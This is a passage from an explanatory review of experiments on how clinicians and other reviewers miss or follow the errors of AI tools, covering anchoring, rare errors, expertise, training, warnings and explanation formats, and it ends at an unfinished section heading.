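The researchers also looked at which side of 25% each estimate fell, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the average estimate more accurate. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled experts, because the 560 include all the estimates where the AI was right.

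Moving halfway towards a second opinion can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. The experiment may also overstate the AI's influence, because nobody estimated the images a second time without it. Experts are inconsistent at this task, and some might have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without the AI. But the mammography experiments had similar results. In Milan, radiologists changed about a third of their initially correct readings towards a falsified grade. Anchoring is probably the best established of these mechanisms for AI review.

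### Looking for agreement

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount other evidence. A reviewer with this bias would be worst at catching the errors she would have made herself.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in the same pathology experiment. When the AI's wrong estimate was within 15 points of the expert's own and erred in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 out of 5, against 3.24).

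This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two estimates that are close together are hard to distinguish with a statistical model, and a simpler measure of reliance differed much less (0.55 versus 0.49). People can also reasonably feel more confident when a second source agrees. The researchers recorded the experts' answers but not where they looked, so the experiment can't show that anyone searched selectively.

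The paper describes two earlier studies that help fill the gap. In one, which did not involve AI, 13% of psychiatrists searched mainly for evidence that supported their first diagnosis, and this made them more likely to be wrong. In the other, doctors judged the risk of repeated ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none revised a wrong initial judgement that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. For AI review, then, there is fair evidence that false agreement reassures people, but very little that it makes them search selectively.

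### Time pressure

The pathology experts made their estimates for half of the images under a ten-second countdown, and each image blurred when most of the time had passed. As expected, they relied more on the model under time pressure. The weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the timer to 0.48 with it, and the simpler measure of reliance also rose significantly.

It is less clear that this made errors more common. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times in 280 with the timer and just as often without it. Rosbach and colleagues report that these errors were larger with the timer, at 27.8 percentage points from the truth rather than 19.4. But with 19 cases in each group and errors that varied so widely, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Across all the images, the timer raised experts' average error from 13.6 points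 to 15.3 when they worked unaided, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. A rushed pathologist may therefore have good reason to rely on the model, provided it is usually right.

For clinicians, time pressure usually comes from a long queue of patients or slides rather than a countdown on each one. A pathologist can spend a minute on a difficult slide and make up the time on others, which the timer did not allow. Results from experiments outside medicine are also mixed, and in some of them people relied on automation less when time was short.

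### Fading attention

Reviewers' attention can also fade over a long session. If this were the main problem, they would catch fewer errors at the end of a clinic than at the start, even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

The classic experiments used brief signals, which observers missed if they looked away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A drafted note does too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that the decline seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read real mammograms.

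Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, argue from aviation that AI could still undermine clinicians' vigilance. Their example is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013 after its pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. But pilots can rely on a machine as easily early in a flight as late, so the crash does not show that attention fades over time. In the heart-sound experiment, the clinicians' unaided accuracy held steady over 40 recordings. A day of signing notes is much longer, so their attention might still fade, but there is little direct evidence of this in AI review.

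### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with cluttered pictures a little like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

When targets are rare, people seem to miss more of them because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected a third reason, that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. When 20 young adults looked for tools among other objects, the half who were allowed to reverse their previous answer missed far fewer rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity would matter much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds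 on a scan.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the women had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study.

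| Experiment | Missed when half of cases had a target | Missed when 1% or 2% did |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | 30% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six readers found seven of those 15 in the later session, so those seven were visible. The radiologists also recalled fewer of the healthy women in the clinic (20%, against 27% in the test), as they would if they required stronger evidence before recalling someone, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, since one was real work and the other a test. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would make the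 extra misses there harder to attribute to low motivation.

Trying harder gives mixed results. Wolfe's group later tested seven remedies, including making people slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and that this also raised false alarms. Kunar's team asked volunteers with no medical training to look for cancers on mammograms. Signing a pledge to do their best did not reduce the number of cancers they missed, but hearing about the medical importance of the task did. Another group was falsely told that it was missing about 40% of cancers. It then missed fewer, but raised more false alarms and was no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. These volunteers had lowered their threshold for reporting a cancer, which may be what many people do when they try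 to be careful.

All of these targets were objects or cancers. In AI review the rare target is a wrong output, and most of the evidence that rarity has the same effect on reviewers is by analogy. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) came closer to testing this directly. In it, 152 volunteers without medical training searched mammograms, 10% of which showed a cancer, with a computer message that was wrong a third of the time. They missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the message was wrong. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), breast radiologists read mammograms without AI and then with it, but half of the women had cancer both times. A proper test would have to compare how often reviewers miss errors from a model that is often wrong and from one that is rarely wrong.

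Some kinds of error will also be much rarer than errors in general. A model that is wrong in 1% of its notes might give a wrong dose in one note in a thousand. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

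### When the model improves

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of its outputs and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. In 1,000 outputs, they catch 30 of the 50 errors and miss 20. A new version is wrong in only 1% of its outputs, and the reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch 30% of them. In 1,000 outputs, they catch 3 of the 10 errors and miss 7.

Patients are safer with the new version, although review now removes three errors instead of 30. A hospital that assumed its reviewers still caught 60% of errors would expect four to get through, but seven do. The improvement also depends on what kind of errors remain. If the remaining errors did three times as much harm on average as the old ones, those seven would do slightly more harm in total than the original 20.

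This can happen without anyone becoming careless. The first invented reviewer in the opening section also caught 60% of errors. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the odds that an output is right rise from 19:1 to 99:1. By the rule in that section, she should now require about five times as much evidence before rejecting an output. If she can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before ($d'$ is still 2.0) and weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way, her catch rate falls to 28%.

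| Per 1,000 outputs | 5% wrong | 1% wrong, threshold adjusted | 1% wrong, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Errors let through | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 38 | 5 | 40 |

If she kept her old threshold, she would catch three more errors but reject about 35 more correct outputs. That could well be worthwhile for drug doses and a waste of time for routine letters. She can't tell from an instruction to "be careful" which threshold the hospital would prefer.

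### When checking means redoing the work

A thorough check can take nearly as long as the task itself, as it would have for the drafted reply that missed diabetic ketoacidosis. If people weigh the time and effort of checking against the benefit, we would expect them to check less when checking takes longer, and when they think an error is unlikely or harmless.

When a model makes fewer errors, finding each one takes longer. Suppose a doctor can check a note perfectly in five minutes. If 5% of the notes contain an error, she needs an average of 100 minutes to find one. If 1% do, she needs more than eight hours.

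The survey of 319 knowledge workers mentioned earlier gives some idea of how people make this choice. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for three real examples each of using it. Participants said that they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%), and were less likely to say so when they trusted the AI more. Over a third described checking the AI's information against an outside source. Those who did not think critically gave reasons such as not having time or not seeing it as part of their job. Microsoft Research, where most of the team worked, later wrote that people may review less critically when a task seems to have low stakes.

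A survey like this relies on what people remember doing and the reasons they give, so it can't show whether they did the checks or whether the checks found any errors. It also can't show that trust made them think less, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The researchers explained critical thinking to the participants with examples beforehand, which made the question clearer but may have led some people to recall more of it than they had done.

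Researchers who use AI to write code also seem to prefer checks that take little effort. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts of how researchers decided that the code was acceptable. Over half mentioned running it, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they described, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. These are self-reports too, so some checks may have been left out. But O'Brien and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied on an AI more when its output took more effort to check. The effect of effort on checking is therefore fairly well supported in general, though nobody seems to have measured it directly in clinicians who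 sign AI drafts.

### Errors that nobody sees

People do use a model less after they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, depending on the group. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed before seeing the result, and at the end they saw the percentage of errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

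The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The adjustment was in the right direction but small. If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. But they had to write their own requests, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

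These participants could not overlook an error, because the experimenters pointed out every one. A clinician who misses an error thinks the output is correct, so she has no reason to trust the model less and may even trust it more. In the example above, leaving false alarms aside, the reviewers would see errors in 3% of the old model's outputs and 0.3% of the new one's, when the true rates are 5% and 1%. The error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but reviewers would think it had fallen to a tenth. If they then relax further, they will catch fewer errors and the model will look even more accurate.

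## Do expertise, training, warnings or rewards protect the reviewer?

Hospitals could try to counter these pressures by assigning experienced reviewers, training them, warning them that the model makes mistakes, or rewarding them for being right. Any of these might help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, or might just make them reject more outputs, including correct ones.

### Expertise

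Clinicians with more experience usually follow wrong advice less often, but the size of the difference varies a lot. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong, but this was still more than twice the share that inexperienced radiologists got right.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much sharper contrast. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The ten junior residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and in 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Where the AI understated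 the risk of a cancer, the juniors' score fell from 92% to 48%. The juniors were somewhat less confident in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of three out of five, against four for the right ones.

The senior residents may have had an easier task than Dratsch's radiologists. The reports already described what the images showed, so they only had to know what the findings meant. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points.

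The study of brain scans described earlier used real images, and its very experienced readers also held firm. False AI marks raised the number of follow-up MRI scans that inexperienced readers recommended from 9 to 21 out of a possible 30. Among very experienced readers the number went from 8 to 6. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* also shows what happened to the true marks:

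| Readers | Aneurysms found, alone | Aneurysms found, with AI | Specificity, alone | Specificity, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 69% | 100% | 81% | 66% |
| Very experienced | 94% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

The very experienced readers resisted the AI's false marks without ignoring its true ones, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart and not just more reluctant to follow the AI. But each group had only three readers, and the inexperienced readers gained far more from the AI.

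Other studies found smaller differences by expertise. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%.

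In one study, physicians seemed completely resistant to an AI's errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with and without an AI that was right about four times in five. The AI's wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the clinicians caught the AI's errors.

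The data don't establish that the physicians resisted wrong advice. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. A participant counted as deferential if their only correct diagnoses were on cases the AI also got right. But the task was hard enough that someone could ignore the AI, misdiagnose the two or three cases it got wrong, and still count as deferential.

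The same study is better evidence that physicians reject good advice. On the four main diseases, the AI was right in eight cases out of ten. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60%. When the AI was right, they therefore put its diagnosis first at most 41% of the time and left it off their list at least a quarter of the time. Copying the AI would have more than doubled the accuracy of their first diagnosis, though some caution was reasonable because they had a photograph and no medical history.

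Specialists can be just as reluctant to follow AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement. The paper's own participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw. The radiologists in the Stockholm screening trial behaved more like the dermatologists, recalling few of the women flagged only by the AI.

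In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with experience of AI were less likely to adopt its errors, partly because they changed their minds less often. They switched to the AI's wrong answers 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without experience. They also switched less often when they were wrong and the AI was right (47.1% against 51.0%). This second difference was smaller, so they were also slightly better at telling when to switch.

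On balance, expertise helps reviewers catch more AI errors, and experts who do the task well without AI can catch more without raising more false alarms. Skill at the particular task probably matters more than seniority. A physician who recognises one skin disease in nine has little basis for checking the model's answers, however long she has practised.

### Training

Qazi and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026) ran the best-known trial of whether physicians trained in AI still follow a language model's errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources.

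The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final choice and the next steps in investigating the patient (Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025).

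*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, reports mean scores of 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six patients, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the group given flawed advice scored about 62% on the affected patients, about 23 points lower than it would have with good advice. The loss was presumably larger among those who read the recommendations.

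It is less clear how much of this was harm. Both groups had access to GPT-4o and there was no unaided group, so the comparison is between wrong advice and right advice. If the physicians would have scored 62% on those three patients unaided, the errors only deprived them of help. The score also doesn't measure how often physicians caught the errors, because a physician could reject the wrong diagnosis and lose points elsewhere, or accept it and still earn some points for listing the right one second.

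Every participant had finished the course before the researchers formed the groups, so the trial didn't test the effect of training. It shows that wrong advice can still lower physicians' scores after 20 hours of instruction, but not how many errors the course prevented, if any.

To measure what training changes, researchers would have to train a random half of the clinicians and then count the errors that both halves catch. The clinical studies that come closest all lack an untrained group:

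- *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with 60 physicians, all of them trained in AI.
- *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations before using a chatbot to work on a diagnosis.
- *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which the next section takes up, randomised 72 physicians who had already had AI training.

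*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher on test cases when they used AI after a tailored course than they had before the course. No group used AI without training, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. They considered adding such a group, but expected few doctors to sit the long tests twice without a course in return.

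After the course, the doctors also rated AI as more accurate and were more willing to use it. That may well be an improvement for doctors who had been ignoring good advice. But it also suggests they had become more inclined to accept AI output, in which case they would catch a smaller share of its errors unless they also got better at spotting them.

Randomised comparisons exist outside medicine. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, and 133 others did not. The first group scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4), and trust in AI fell in both groups. The researchers were studying persuasion, so they didn't measure whether either group caught more errors.

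Skitka's flight simulator experiment is still the more relevant one, though it is decades old and its participants were students. Those who had learned about both kinds of error followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. If the same held for clinical notes, a trained doctor would delete more invented symptoms but overlook as many missing allergies as before. The students may have followed fewer false instructions because they got better at checking the gauges or simply because they became less obedient. There isn't yet enough evidence to say whether training has either effect on clinicians.

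### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning that takes a few seconds to read is enough to protect people from AI errors. The participants were 175 students in the first experiment and 441 online volunteers in the other two, none of them recruited as clinicians. They judged whether tissue samples were positive or negative for a fictitious disease. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the answer depended only on which colour was more common.

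An AI labelled the first 60 samples. It mislabelled ten of them, all of the same type, for example samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, the warning was that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that received no recommendations.

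The table compares the samples the AI got wrong with their mirror images (60% dark and 40% light, in the example), which it got right. Wrong answers on the mirror-image samples are false alarms, except in the group without AI.

| Experiment | Message | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right (mirror image) | Repeated the AI's error after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 87% | 7% | 7% |
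| 1 | 80% correct | 80% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 71% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | Can make errors | 83% | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 70% | 6% | 28% |
| 3 | Can make errors | 68% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 65% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | Can make errors, but no AI given | 96% | 13% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings raised the catch rate without many more false alarms. Among the students who read "20% wrong", false alarms on the mirror-image samples rose from 5% to 7%. The signal detection formulas imply that they would have risen to about 14% if the students had only become readier to reject. The warnings probably worked because anyone who looked at the cells could usually see the answer, so people only needed a prompt to look. A warning would probably do less for the Chinese trainees, who had nothing so obvious to look at and could barely tell ChatGPT's faulty exam answers from its correct ones.

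In the third experiment, while the AI was on, people who had read the warning accepted nearly as much wrong advice as those who hadn't, and both groups did far worse than people working alone. The warning was the same as in the second experiment, but its benefit shrank from about 13 points to three. Judging by the spread of scores, the two results differ by little more than one standard error, so a single true benefit of just under ten points could explain both.

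Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often a model is wrong rather than how often it is right. This seems harmless, but the evidence for it is weak because the seven-point difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes, and roughly how many, does not ensure that a reviewer will recognise each one. At the end of the second experiment, 81.6% of the participants who had received no warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 93% of those who had been warned. Yet the unwarned group had followed about 30% of the wrong recommendations. Even if the 18 people who noticed no errors had followed every wrong recommendation, the other 80 must have followed at least 13%. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error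 rate (22.3%, when the true figure was 16.7%) but followed the most wrong advice.

Participants also kept making the AI's errors after the experimenters switched it off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants then misclassified 24% of the samples the AI had got wrong, four times the rate of people who had never used it. Warned participants misclassified 15%, halfway between the other two groups.

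The benefit of the warning probably lasted too, at least for the few minutes the researchers measured. In the second experiment, the warned group made fewer errors overall, and the difference did not shrink significantly once the AI was off. In the other two experiments, the warned group also made fewer errors with the AI off, but neither difference was significant by itself. The warnings did not measurably stop people from extending the AI's error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

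Warnings can also make people distrust a good model. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which participants who read a warning about bias became less likely to trust a fair model. They also cite one in which people accepted less advice after learning the AI's accuracy, whether the researchers expressed it as 80% right or 20% wrong. A hospital that puts the same warning on every tool may therefore lose some of the benefit of its best tools.

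### Rewards

People caught more of the errors in the film quiz when they were paid for accuracy, and in the reasoning test when they were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback. The advice in the quiz was always wrong, so people may just have become less willing to follow any advice. In the reasoning test, they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones but still accepted most of the wrong ones.

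None of these participants were clinicians. Clinicians already have strong reasons to get a diagnosis right, so a few cents that may matter to someone solving puzzles online may add nothing to a doctor's motivation. For clinical review, the evidence for expertise is therefore much stronger than the evidence for payment.

Clinicians' existing incentives can also push them towards accepting an output. In the brain scan study, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another reader said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a mark, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. A bonus for accuracy would have to outweigh the fear of overruling the AI and being wrong.

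## Which ways of presenting an output help reviewers catch its errors?

A hospital can also change what its reviewers see. The software might explain an answer, link it to a source, mark it as doubtful, or hide it until the clinician has recorded her own. Any of these can affect how reviewers respond to right outputs differently from how they respond to wrong ones. An explanation, for example, might make reviewers follow the model more often, even when it is wrong.

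### Explanations

In early tests, explanations did not reliably help people catch a model's errors, although developers had hoped they would show where its reasoning went wrong. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help, and those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model on patients with acute respiratory failure. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not reliably correct this.

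Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's prose explanation gives reasons why its answer might be correct, but does not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affected the accuracy and confidence of 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. Each student answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with either no explanations, correct ones, or plausible but misleading ones. According to *Study*, a news summary of the trial by Solan (2026), accuracy was 21% with no explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount, from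 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale.

Each misleading explanation promoted a particular wrong option. Those options made up 70% of the errors in the group that saw the misleading explanations, or about 64% of all that group's answers, compared with 20% of answers in the group without explanations.

The correct explanations helped surprisingly little. Students who believed whatever they read should have followed those too, and scored far more than 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations didn't point as clearly to one option. The questions were also very hard for these students, since 21% is about what they would get by guessing among five options. So the trial is good evidence that a persuasive wrong explanation can mislead a novice, but weak evidence that a correct one doesn't help. None of the groups seems to have seen an AI's answer without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the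 harm came from the explanation rather than the wrong answer.

Two larger experiments did make that comparison. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students chose drugs for 15 patients, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Adding a language model's explanation to the AI's answer and confidence score raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong.

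In both experiments, explanations improved overall accuracy but made people worse at catching errors. By these figures, explanations raise overall accuracy if the model is right more than 44% of the time in the first task, or 58% in the second. But overall accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. At GPT-4o's actual accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good if following a wrong recommendation were over three and a half times as bad as not following a right one.

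Even without such weighting, explanations left some of Khanna's students slightly worse off overall. Among those who were competent but suitably unsure of themselves, explanations added only 3.6 points when the advice was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong.

Practising doctors may respond differently. The primary care physicians in Xu's study gained about 26 points from the AI's answer alone and 18 from an answer with a language model's explanation, though chance could explain the difference. But with these explanations, more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate, which was hardly true when they worked without AI. Results for dermatologists are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations raised trust without improving accuracy. A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like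 explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small gain in accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Neither overall result shows whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors.

### When an explanation can be checked

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped with both right and wrong answers on one task. Eighty people each solved ten logic problems from the entrance test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each problem, and the researchers chose the problems so that six of its ten answers were right. One group saw only these answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability the model gave to each option.

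| What people saw | Followed the right answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The last column gives a minimum catch rate, because some people may have rejected a wrong answer and then chosen another wrong one. The model's explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to agree with it, but they still failed to correct more than half of the errors.

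Each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. But overall accuracy was much higher with the model's explanations (72.5%) than without them (48.5%).

The same paper reports two studies in which people had to find the missing panel in a visual pattern. Explanations didn't help in either study. In the first, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In the second, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, whereas those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and the two groups received answers from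 different models.

Explanations may help with logic problems because everything the reader needs is on the page. She can check each step against the text and may notice one that doesn't follow. With a visual puzzle, she can read a description of the shapes but still has to work out the rule herself. Explanations therefore seem most useful when checking a step is easier than solving the problem. If so, a doctor should benefit from seeing how a model calculated a drug dose from a child's weight, because she can redo the multiplication. She would gain much less from a paragraph on why a heart sound is normal.

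A study of radiologists shows why it matters to look at wrong answers separately. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from brief descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with the most likely first. The group that saw the reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than the group that saw short answers.

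In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they came as short answers. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. GPT-4 was also more accurate when told to reason (80% against 75%), so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice. Where all three versions of the output were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

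The list did much worse. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so the reader stops thinking of others. That explanation is plausible. However, each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and these were not all for the same patients. This test is worth repeating with more cases because doctors are used to working from lists of possible diagnoses.

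### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets the reader check a claim against something other than the model. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. They looked for sources to verify details and took contradictions in the text as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

The researchers then tested both observations in an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search tool based on language models. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable links.

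| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Clickable sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | | Fell |

People caught more errors with sources than with explanations, though explanations did more to make them accept correct answers. Both made people more confident in their final answers.

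Links to sources can only help people who open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on the links. A link can also make an answer look reliable when the source doesn't support it. GPT-5's faulty references in the orthopaedic exam could have had this effect.

An AI scribe could link each sentence of a visit note to the part of the conversation it came from. A doctor who suspected that a symptom was invented could then check it in seconds. These links would not help with omitted details, which have no sentence in the note to link from. To reveal omissions, the software would have to show the parts of the conversation that the note had not used. Kim's experiment did not test this kind of display.

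Contradictions are harder to use, since nobody would add them to a note on purpose. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight those that occur naturally. Highlighting would show the doctor where to look, but it wouldn't help with wrong answers that are internally consistent, which may become a larger share of the errors as models write more coherent text.

### Marking doubtful outputs

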